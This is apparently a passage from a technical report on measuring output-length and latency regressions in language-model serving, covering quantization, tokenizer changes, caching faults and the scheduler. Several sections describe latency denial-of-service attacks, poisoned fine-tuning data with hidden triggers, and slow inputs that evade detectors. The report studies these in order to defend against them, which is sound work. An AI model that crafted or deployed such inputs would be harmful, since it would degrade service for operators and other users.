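To rule out chance, the algorithm then shuffles the values many times and checks how often the shuffled series reaches a *Q* at least as large. If this is rare, it accepts the change point and searches the data on each side in the same way. Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues (2023) found that random shuffling could give different results on the same data, and replaced it with a t-test in their open-source tool, *Hunter*.

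*8 Years of Optimizing Apache Otava (2025)* explains that the algorithm uses values both before and after each point. This makes it less sensitive to single outliers, but also slow to detect changes. MongoDB requires at least three results after a change, and alerts in its main project typically came five to six days after the faulty code. The algorithm can also miss a regression if a fix follows quickly. Daly and colleagues recommend outlier detection for judging a single new result.

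The number of alarms fell sharply. Over three months in 2019, the algorithm found 12,321 change points in only 178 code versions. 126 of these versions matched a ticket for a problem or improvement that the team considered worth tracking. The rest included noise that the algorithm handles poorly because it is correlated over time, such as noise from the cloud provider. To recognise such noise, MongoDB also runs "canary" tests, whose results should change only if the test system itself changes.

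A larger evaluation supports the approach but shows how much the results depend on the settings. In *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) had 14 experts mark changes in 1,500 series from MongoDB, the SAP HANA database and Oracle's GraalVM, which runs other programs, and then tested 12 detection methods. The average F1 score was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 with the best settings for each series. Choosing the best settings required knowing the experts' answers, so 0.90 is an upper limit. MongoDB's method scored 0.86 with its defaults. The experts did not always agree. Of the 3,286 change points that at least two experts marked, only 1,938 were marked by three or more.

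All three systems are conventional software, and no published evaluation appears to have tested these methods on a language model's token counts or cap-hit rates. Doing so would be harder mainly because users' prompts also change. Answers might get longer in September, for example, because students have returned. A tester can separate changes in the model from changes in the prompts by sending the same few hundred prompts every day and monitoring the results as a second series, much as MongoDB does with its canary tests.

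### Quantization

Quantization is the best-studied cause of longer output. Lian and colleagues measured reasoning traces at a temperature of 0 on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The table shows the average change in trace length and the change in accuracy (in percentage points) relative to full precision.

| Method | Length, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Length, Qwen3-30B | Accuracy, Qwen3-30B |
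|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, simple rounding | +42.5% | −11.3 | +43.0% | +0.8 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | +12.0% | −0.9 | +3.7% | −0.2 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +8.2% | +0.7 | +14.4% | −0.7 |
| 4-bit, HQQ | +6.0% | −1.8 | +3.9% | +2.5 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | +48.7% | −5.4 | +19.0% | −0.1 |
| 3-bit, AWQ | +276.1% | −26.8 | +32.8% | −6.4 |
| 3-bit, HQQ | +292.1% | −17.0 | +60.1% | −10.4 |

An accuracy test alone would miss the regression in the first row. On Qwen3-30B, simple rounding to 4 bits left accuracy slightly higher but made traces 43% longer, enough to cancel even a 1.4-fold gain in speed. The other 4-bit methods lengthened traces by 4 to 14%, so their answers should still arrive sooner on average.

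The name of the quantization method is not enough to identify a version. GPTQ uses sample text to adjust the model's weights. When Lian and colleagues changed that text from Wikipedia to the model's own mathematical reasoning, the average trace of the 3-bit Qwen3-4B fell from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000, and accuracy rose from 28% to 65%. Two releases of the same model labeled "3-bit GPTQ" could therefore differ in trace length by a factor of 2.5.

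Agents show the same effect. On a benchmark of tasks with several rounds of tool calls, the 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B wrote 23.5% more reasoning tokens but made almost the same number of calls (7.46 compared with 7.44). A test that counted only calls would have missed the increase in tokens.

*From Tokens to Energy Flexibility (2026)*, however, ran 750 general chat prompts on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and found outputs 0.25 to 5.36% shorter after quantization. The prompts explain at least part of the disagreement, since they led to answers of about 2,000 tokens, while the competition problems in the other study led to traces of around 20,000. A small error has more chances to change the course of a long trace. The decrease may also be noise, because with σ = 0.5, a test of 750 prompts would reliably detect only changes of about 5% or more. Consistent with the table, *Quantization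 Hurts Reasoning? (2025)* found that lengths stayed close to the original with mild compression and grew with 3-bit weights, or when weights, intermediate values and cache all had 4 bits. The growth was clearest in a small model.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer (2026)* offers an explanation for the longer traces. At points where the original model was uncertain about the next token, the quantized model more often chose words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. In up to 52% of the quantized models' failures, the correct answer had already appeared in the trace. Reducing the probability of these words shortened traces without lowering average accuracy.

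In extreme cases, the model keeps generating until it reaches the output limit. Some newer models replace all or part of the growing key-value cache with a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size. *STEPQuant (2026)* reports that simple 4-bit quantization of this state made a Kimi model write an average of about 63,400 tokens per problem on one mathematics competition and 64,220 on another, with almost no correct answers. The limit was 65,536 tokens, so most outputs must have come close to it or reached it. The paper's own 4-bit method kept both length and accuracy close to the original.

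### Cache compression

Compressing the key-value cache saves memory and lets a server handle more requests at once, but two studies appear to disagree about its effect on latency. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving (2026)* found little effect on the time to first token and concluded that developers can safely use compression in interactive services. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving (2025)* found that compression tends to lengthen responses, which can delay the complete answer even when throughput improves.

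Both results can be true, because the first token arrives before the extra length is generated. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the conclusion that compression is safe. It holds for users who start reading at once, but an agent that needs the complete answer before its next step would have to wait longer.

### A new tokenizer

In April 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer at the same price per token as Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same input takes roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. The new model also reasons more at higher effort settings, and Anthropic raised the default effort in its coding agent, Claude Code. A user who upgraded could therefore get three changes that affect token use at once.

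To separate them, a tester can first run the new model at the old effort setting, then count characters as well as tokens to isolate the tokenizer's effect. If an answer grows from 1,000 tokens to 1,350 but has the same number of characters, the tokenizer accounts for the whole increase.

The published evidence on the net effect is mixed. Anthropic reports lower token use at every effort level on an internal coding evaluation, but recommends that customers measure the difference on their own traffic. Summerville's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* does this for OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many models, and reports that costs rose 12 to 27% for users who moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, except on short prompts. Those users may have given the new model different tasks, so the comparison is not paired. In Anthropic's evaluation, the model works alone from a single prompt, which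 Anthropic says may not represent interactive use.

### Reasoning defaults and a caching fault

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from spring 2026 that were meant to reduce delay or output length but made the product worse.

| Introduced | Change | Problem | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
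| 26 March | Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed an idle session | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Instruction to keep messages short | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 20 April |

The first change was a response to a regression in efficiency. In February, Anthropic had set the default for Opus 4.6 to high effort, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort reduced the delay with only slightly lower quality in internal tests, but users preferred the better answers from high effort. A version comparison can measure delay and quality, but not which of the two users care about more.

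The second change is the clearest example of a caching fault. It was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the start of each request no longer matched the text in the cache and the server had to process it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Such a fault could add a lot of computation for agents, which resend their history with every call.

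The fault passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. A suite of single prompts could not have caught it, because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A test for this kind of fault has to open a session, leave it idle past the time limit, send several more messages and check the number of uncached input tokens on each turn. Two unrelated experiments also hid the problem inside the company. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

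### End tokens and fine-tuning data

A model learns during training which token ends an answer, and the serving software has a separate setting for the token at which it stops. If the two differ, the model produces its end token, the software treats it as ordinary text, and the output continues until the cap. The time per token stays the same while the cap-hit rate jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100%, so a handful of prompts is enough to detect the fault. The fault is harder to detect if the model uses several end tokens, such as one after a normal answer and another after a tool call, and the setting omits only one. The test prompts should therefore cover every way an answer can end.

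Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can cause a similar fault in the model itself. If a script cuts long examples off at a maximum length, the model trains on long answers with no end token to mark where they stop. A similar problem occurs if the training program ignores the end token when it calculates the error. A developer can check for both problems before training by counting the examples that finish with an end token and have that token included in the error calculation.

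An attacker could also add such examples on purpose. Gu and colleagues list poisoned training data, hidden triggers and altered weights as ways to deliver a latency attack, and say that these attacks exploit the same weaknesses as slow inputs. But a poisoned model may behave normally until a certain phrase appears. If 1 request in 10,000 contains the phrase, a sample of 2,900 requests would miss it three times out of four. Checking the source of the training data is therefore a better defence than a larger sample. There seems to be no published evaluation of how often comparing versions would expose such a model.

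### Search results as a regression suite

Slow inputs found by search tools can become permanent tests. The tester first reruns each input on the version where the tool found it and keeps only those that are slow again. The tester then records each remaining input's exact text, settings and usual range of output lengths. A test suite works best with a mix of ordinary prompts, hard questions that need long answers, and these slow inputs, with results reported separately for each group. The slow inputs are rare in real traffic, so including them in the overall average would distort it.

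If a saved input is still slow on the new version, the weakness remains. An input that is no longer slow is only weak evidence of a fix, because many slow inputs, such as the sponge examples for translators, depend on the details of one model. A new tokenizer can also split the saved text differently, so the new version may not receive the token sequence that the search found.

Choosing test inputs because they failed on the old version adds a bias in favour of the new one. Suppose a tester saves 100 inputs whose outputs reached the length cap on the old version, and only 30 of them do so on the new one. The old version's rate is 100% only because of how the tester chose the inputs. If a fresh search on the new version finds another 100 such inputs in as many queries as the original search took, the new version is no safer than the old one.

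To compare the two versions fairly, a developer would run the search on both with the same seeds and number of queries, then count the slow inputs it finds on each. This takes far more computation than rerunning a saved suite, so a developer might do it only for new models and use the saved inputs for smaller changes. No published study appears to have tracked a saved suite across several releases of the same model, so how quickly one becomes outdated is unknown.

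## When longer output slows a service, and what limits it

Users always wait longer for an answer that runs to the output cap. When Feng and colleagues changed one token in each of 500 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the number of output tokens rose by 177% on average and the response time by 157%. On a phone, a longer answer also drains the battery. The same researchers ran a T5 model on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ and gave it one sentence 300 times, which used less than 1% of the battery. With one character added to the sentence, the 300 runs used 30%.

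On a shared server, a long answer may also delay other users, depending on how the serving software divides the processor and its memory among requests.

### Batching and the shared cache

Servers process requests in batches, and each decoding step produces a token for every request in the batch. Older software used static batching, which starts a batch of requests together and accepts no others until all of them have finished. Suppose three answers take 200 tokens each, a fourth takes 8,000, and each step takes 25 milliseconds. The first three finish after 5 seconds, but their places stay empty for another 195 seconds while new requests wait.

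With continuous batching, the software can change the batch after every decoding step. When an answer finishes, the next waiting request immediately takes its place. The 8,000-token answer still occupies one place for 200 seconds, but the other places remain available. With chunked prefill, the software reads a long prompt in pieces of, for example, 512 tokens and generates tokens for other requests in between.

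All running requests share the memory for the key-value cache, and each request uses more of it with every token until the answer ends. For example, the weights of Qwen3-8B take up about 16 gigabytes. On a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, of which the software may use 90%, that leaves at most 27 gigabytes for the cache. At about 147 kilobytes per token, the cache holds roughly 180,000 tokens, which is enough for 360 requests of 500 tokens each but only 22 requests of 8,192 tokens.

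When this memory runs low, a long answer can delay other users in two ways. The first is head-of-line blocking. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the first request in the queue does not fit into memory, all the requests behind it wait too, even those small enough to fit. The second is preemption. If the running requests need more memory than is left, vLLM interrupts the one that started most recently, deletes its cache and puts it back at the front of the queue. Before that answer can continue, the server has to reprocess its prompt and all the tokens generated so far.

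### What other users noticed

In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026), Wang, Fan and colleagues measured how much ordinary users were delayed while other requests produced long answers. They ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on an Nvidia L40S, a GPU with 48 GB of memory, in batches of 16. When LoopLLM prompts made up 50 to 75% of the requests, ordinary users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Their time per output token rose by about 7%, because each decoding step read a fuller cache. They concluded that methods of this kind are "largely ineffective against modern LLM serving systems".

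Their main experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compared a new attack, which puts pressure directly on the scheduler and the cache, with three methods for lengthening output. The table shows ordinary users' average time to first token in seconds. The last column gives the results for two versions of the new attack.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Attack on the scheduler |
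|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 and 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 and 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 and 16.08 |

The attack on the scheduler usually caused by far the longest delays, and on Qwen3-8B and Gemma it also had a lower token cost than the other methods. But ExtendAttack raised the wait about 80-fold on Gemma and 166-fold on DeepSeek-R1, so longer output alone can also cause severe delays. A few users waited much longer than the average. With LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B, the average wait was 1.80 seconds, but 1% of ordinary requests waited 58 seconds or more.

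Longer output harmed the service in the cases where the server preempted requests. The server preempted no requests under Engorgio on any of the three models, but 1,104 under LoopLLM on Qwen3-8B. Memory probably also explains why LoopLLM had so little effect in the first experiment, where each request in a batch of 16 would have needed about 11,000 tokens to fill the cache. The two experiments also ran under different conditions, since the first experiment's increase of 5 milliseconds, or 7%, implies a baseline of about 71 milliseconds per token, compared with 35 in the second.

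Engorgio's result is weak evidence that long answers are harmless, because the attack may have produced few of them. On Qwen3-8B, an Engorgio request used about a tenth as many resources as a LoopLLM request, which suggests much shorter output. This would fit the earlier finding that Engorgio rarely works on newer chat models.

How much an attack slows a service also depends on the serving software. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with SGLang, another open-source program. On Gemma, LoopLLM raised the average wait to 267 seconds, compared with 212 seconds under the attack on the scheduler. On DeepSeek-R1, the waits were about equal, at 58 seconds under ExtendAttack and 55 under the attack on the scheduler. When SGLang accepts a request, it reserves room for up to 4,096 future output tokens, so requests with a high output cap can block the queue before the memory is full.

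The study shows that long answers barely delay other users as long as the server has free slots and memory. It does not show whether commercial services are vulnerable, because the researchers attacked only their own server, which ran models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and only observed a production system. When they spread the model over eight processors, an attack of the same strength no longer worked.

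### A queueing example

Suppose a server runs up to 16 requests at once and receives two per second. An ordinary answer has 200 tokens and takes 25 milliseconds per token, so it occupies one of the 16 places for 5 seconds, and 10 places are busy on average. Under the usual textbook assumptions about random arrivals and varying answer lengths, a request waits an average of 0.05 seconds before it starts.

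If one answer now runs to a cap of 8,192 tokens, it occupies one place for 205 seconds. The other requests share the remaining 15 places, and their average wait rises to 0.10 seconds, which nobody would notice.

The result is different if some share of all requests runs to the cap:

| Requests that run to the cap | Average output (tokens) | Places needed, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 10.0 |
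| 1% | 280 | 14.0 |
| 1.5% | 320 | 16.0 |
| 2% | 360 | 18.0 |

At 1%, the server keeps up on average. But about four long answers are running at a typical moment, and roughly an eighth of the time there are seven or more. That leaves at most nine places, which is too few for the ordinary requests, so a queue builds until some of the long answers end.

At 2%, the server completes 1.78 requests per second while 2 arrive, so the queue grows by about 13 requests per minute. After ten minutes, 133 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 75 seconds before it starts. Total output has grown by only 80%. At night, when one request arrives per second, the same 2% would need only 9 places and cause no queue.

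The example is still optimistic, because it assumes that memory never runs out and that a decoding step takes the same time however full the cache is. It also shows that an amplification factor alone cannot predict the effect on a service. The long answers are 41 times the normal length in every row, but the outcome ranges from no noticeable delay to a queue that keeps growing.

### When a slower model becomes a failed service

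Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether extra work in a model becomes a failure of the system around it. The first two are the slowed stage's share of the total time and the slack, which is the time to spare before a deadline. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time *T*, and an input makes that stage *A* times slower, then

overall slowdown = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

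and the system misses a deadline *D* only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

For example, a service might recognise speech, translate it and read out the translation. It normally takes 2 seconds, including 0.4 seconds for translation, and users give up after 5 seconds. Here *f* is 0.2 and *D*/*T* is 2.5, so translation has to take more than 8.5 times as long as usual before anyone gives up. If an ordinary translation has 24 tokens and the cap is 512, a translation that reaches the cap takes about 21 times as long and the user waits 10.1 seconds. With a cap of 200, it takes 8.3 times as long and the user waits 4.9 seconds. With the lower cap, even the best search can't find an input that makes the service miss the deadline unless something else slows it down too.

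The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. In a driving system that Gu and colleagues cite, an attack made the object tracker 454 times slower but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower, because tracking normally takes a small part of the pipeline's running time.

The third condition is existing caps and timeouts, which turn a delay into a different failure, such as an incomplete translation or an error message, that a test of response times would miss. In one system made of several models, batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds did not stop an attack. The operator had to choose between letting throughput collapse and losing 96.7% of the data.

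The slowdown also depends on whether delays accumulate and whether users share the affected resource. Both are true in the queueing example. Near full capacity, a small increase in demand can cause a large delay. Gu and colleagues describe a service that sends difficult inputs from small devices to a shared cloud model. An attack raised demand on the cloud 2.16-fold, and the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how the requests were spread over time.

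The last condition is the fallback, meaning what the system does when a result is late. The speech translator could show the original words as text, and users would lose little. If it instead resends the request while the first copy is still running, the fallback adds to the load. A tester should deliberately let the deadline pass and observe what the system does.

### When tokens take different amounts of work

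Token counts are a good measure of slowdown if the model does about the same work for each token. Some models save time by doing less work on easy inputs, and an input that prevents this can slow the model without adding any tokens.

An early-exit model can stop after any of several layers once its confidence in the result is high enough. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on early-exit versions of BERT, a model that classifies text. Under attack, the average input passed through 11.49 layers, compared with a little over 6 normally, so the model did nearly twice the work on text of similar length. Attacks designed only to make such models misclassify text also slowed them down.

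Other models skip tokens that seem unimportant, so later layers have less to process. An attack called No-Skim prevents this and raises the number of operations by a factor of 2 to 3. A test that counted only the tokens entering the model would not detect this increase.

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many large chat models, have several sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Suppose each expert runs on its own processor and a batch contains 800 tokens, which makes 1,600 assignments. If the router spreads them evenly, each processor handles 200. If it sends every token to the same two experts, two processors handle 800 each and the other six are idle. The layer finishes only when the busiest processor does, so the experts' computation takes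 four times as long as with an even spread.

*RepetitionCurse*, which Gu and colleagues cite, used prompts of repeated tokens to cause this kind of imbalance and raised latency on Mixtral-8x7B by a factor of 3.06. The formula for the overall slowdown makes this figure plausible, since a fourfold slowdown of the experts would produce it if they normally took about 69% of the time. The effect depends on how the operator distributes the experts, so the same prompts might do little on a server that keeps all eight on one processor.

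Speculative decoding also makes the work per token vary. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions. The speedup is smaller when the next tokens are hard to predict. Gu and colleagues caution that even with no speedup, the system may be no slower than ordinary decoding, and it is an open question whether an attacker can reliably cause a larger slowdown.

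For such systems, a tester needs to record the number of layers used per token, the share of tokens skipped, or the load on the busiest expert relative to the average. A tester who can't get these figures can compare the time per output token for test inputs and ordinary inputs of the same length, on a machine with no other traffic.

### Which limits guarantee anything

Security guidance treats these problems as a risk that operators should manage. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. The entry covers both degraded service and runaway costs, and its recommendations include rate limits, timeouts and monitoring. The available measures differ in what they guarantee:

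| Measure | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap or time limit | A maximum per request | Cuts off long answers |
| Quota or admission limit | A maximum per customer or for the whole server | Delays or rejects ordinary requests |
| Statistical stopping rule | A limited risk of error, under certain assumptions | Assumptions may fail for unusual inputs |
| Learned length control | Nothing, but lowers the average | A few answers can still run to the cap |
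| Instruction to be brief | Nothing, but lowers the average | The model may ignore it |
| Input detector | Nothing | Misses some slow inputs and blocks some ordinary ones |

#### Input detectors

Feng and colleagues built a detector that stops slow inputs before the model generates much output. It uses a support vector machine, a simple classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of data. The classifier uses internal values the model already computes, so it adds at most 1% to the time and energy of an ordinary generation.

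For each of the nine models and each kind of edit, they collected 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 that LLMEffiChecker had edited. They trained the detector on 80% of these and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was at or near 100% in most cases. The lowest result was 83.65%, for character edits on LaMini-GPT. (Some published accuracies, such as 99.98%, are impossible with 400 test inputs, where a single error would give 99.75%. The actual test must have differed from the description.)

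The detector may have learned to recognise the edits rather than the slowdown. On AllenAI's translator, character edits lengthened the output by only 35% on average, yet the detector identified the edited sentences with 100% accuracy. If it reacts to misspellings, it would also block users who make ordinary typing errors. The evaluation could have tested this by including sentences with random typing errors that do not lengthen the output, but it had no such control group.

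As with loop detection, false alarms matter more in real traffic, where slow inputs are rare. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on 200 ordinary inputs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which would block 1,500 requests a day on a service that receives 100,000.

The training and test inputs also came from the same tool. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for slow inputs that also pass it, but the evaluation included none. The puzzles from ReasoningBomb show how badly a detector can do on unfamiliar inputs. According to Gu and colleagues, 99.8% of them passed a detector that read the prompt, and 98.4% passed a combined check of prompt and output. The loop detector in *Breaking the Loop* has an easier task because it looks for repetition that is already happening.

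#### Scheduling and early termination

PD3F (2025), from the researchers who developed AutoDoS, estimates how much work each request will need, schedules requests accordingly, and cuts off outputs that become excessive during generation. Gu and colleagues report that, in tests on six models, it increased the number of users who could access the service under attack by up to 500%.

The figure is a maximum, and it depends on how overloaded the server was without the defence. Gu and colleagues class PD3F among the measures that enforce a firm limit. This is right only if its termination rule is certain to end every output eventually. Its scheduling cannot guarantee a limit because it relies on an estimate, and a short prompt that looks undemanding may still lead to a very long answer. A rule that judges which outputs are excessive can also cut off a long answer the user wanted.

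Wang and colleagues discuss changes to the scheduler. The scheduler could let small requests pass a large one that does not fit into memory, which would remove most of the head-of-line blocking. But a steady stream of small requests could then keep the large one waiting indefinitely. Fair queuing, which divides the server's capacity evenly among customers, can also keep people who work with long documents waiting indefinitely. The scheduler could also preempt the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would often remove a runaway answer, but it would also interrupt legitimate long answers after the server has done most of the work.

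Limiting each customer's cache memory prevents any one account from filling the server, but an attacker can open several accounts. A limit for the whole server prevents this too. In the cloud service that Gu and colleagues describe, such a limit cut the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the service also rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users without an account, up from 2.8%.

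#### Output caps

An output cap is the simplest firm limit. It applies to every input, malicious or not, so an attacker cannot evade it by making a prompt look harmless. It limits the computation needed for decoding but not for processing the prompt.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for the effect of such a cap. On Llama 3.1-8B, none of the four attacks raised the average time to first token. They attribute this to a context limit of 8,192 tokens and the model's tendency to end its answers early. They describe the limit as a property of the model, but Llama 3.1 supports 128,000 tokens, so it was probably a server setting. They call the change in time per output token minimal, although LoopLLM raised it from 32 to 58 milliseconds. The cap did more to limit queueing than to keep answers already in progress from slowing down.

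Caps on output length also cut off legitimate long answers, which is why the NMTSloth and LLMEffiChecker papers reject low caps for translation. The damage is worse for reasoning models, because a reasoning trace that ends early usually leaves no answer, and the server's work is wasted. The hardest questions are the most likely to fail this way.

A cap on each answer does not limit an agent's whole task, so an operator of agents also needs a total budget that includes tool calls and guardrail checks.

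#### Shorter reasoning on average

Several methods shorten reasoning without setting a maximum length. CoT-Valve changes the model's weights so that a developer can adjust the length of its reasoning. On GSM8K, it cut the average trace from 741 to 225 tokens, while accuracy fell by less than 0.2%. Concise CoT instructs the model to reason briefly, which shortened answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. TALE estimates how hard a question is and puts a matching token budget into the prompt.

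These results come from ordinary questions, and Gu and colleagues point out that developers still have to test such methods on inputs designed to cause long reasoning. A prompt instruction is the weakest of these methods because the model can exceed the stated budget, and a user who controls the prompt can remove the instruction.

Shorter average output still helps because it leaves spare capacity. In the queueing example, 2% of requests run to the cap and the server needs 18 places. If brief instructions halve ordinary answers to 100 tokens but don't affect the runaway ones, the server needs only 13.1 places and the queue disappears. The server still fails if the share of runaway answers rises far enough. At 4%, double the original share, it needs 21.2 places.

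*Conformal Thinking* falls between the two groups. It uses a statistical rule to stop the reasoning when the model seems confident enough or unlikely to improve, and keeps the risk of a wrong stop below a chosen level. The guarantee holds only under stated assumptions, which usually include that new questions resemble those used to set the rule, and an attacker's questions may not.

### Measuring both costs

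Every limit has two costs, the work it fails to prevent and the good answers it spoils. A tester can measure them together:

1. Run ordinary requests with and without the limit, including hard questions that need long answers. Record how many answers are cut off, blocked or wrong only when the limit is on.
2. On a test server, send a steady stream of ordinary requests and gradually add slow inputs. Measure the ordinary users' time to first token, time per output token and completed requests, both on average and for the slowest 1%.
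3. Repeat the search for slow inputs with the limit switched on, so that the search can adapt to it.
4. Repeat all three steps for several settings of the limit.

For a cap, the queueing example gives an idea of the second measurement. The table assumes that 2% of requests run to whatever cap the operator chooses:

| Output cap | Places needed, of 16 |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10.8 |
| 2,048 | 11.8 |
| 4,096 | 13.9 |
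| 8,192 | 18.0 |

A cap of 2,048 tokens would leave plenty of room, and it would do little harm in ordinary chat because almost all ShareGPT answers are shorter. But it would cut off most of DeepSeek-R1's answers to competition problems, which averaged about 18,000 tokens. An operator who offers both services would do better with separate caps, and with separate servers or memory quotas so that long reasoning traces cannot fill the cache that chat users need.

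For a detector, the tester varies the threshold instead of the cap and plots the share of slow inputs caught against the share of ordinary requests blocked. The slow inputs from the third step need a separate curve, because a detector can do very well on the inputs it was trained to find and still miss most of the adapted ones. Gu and colleagues found no defence in their survey for which anyone had both tested an attacker who adapts to it and measured the effect on the complete system.
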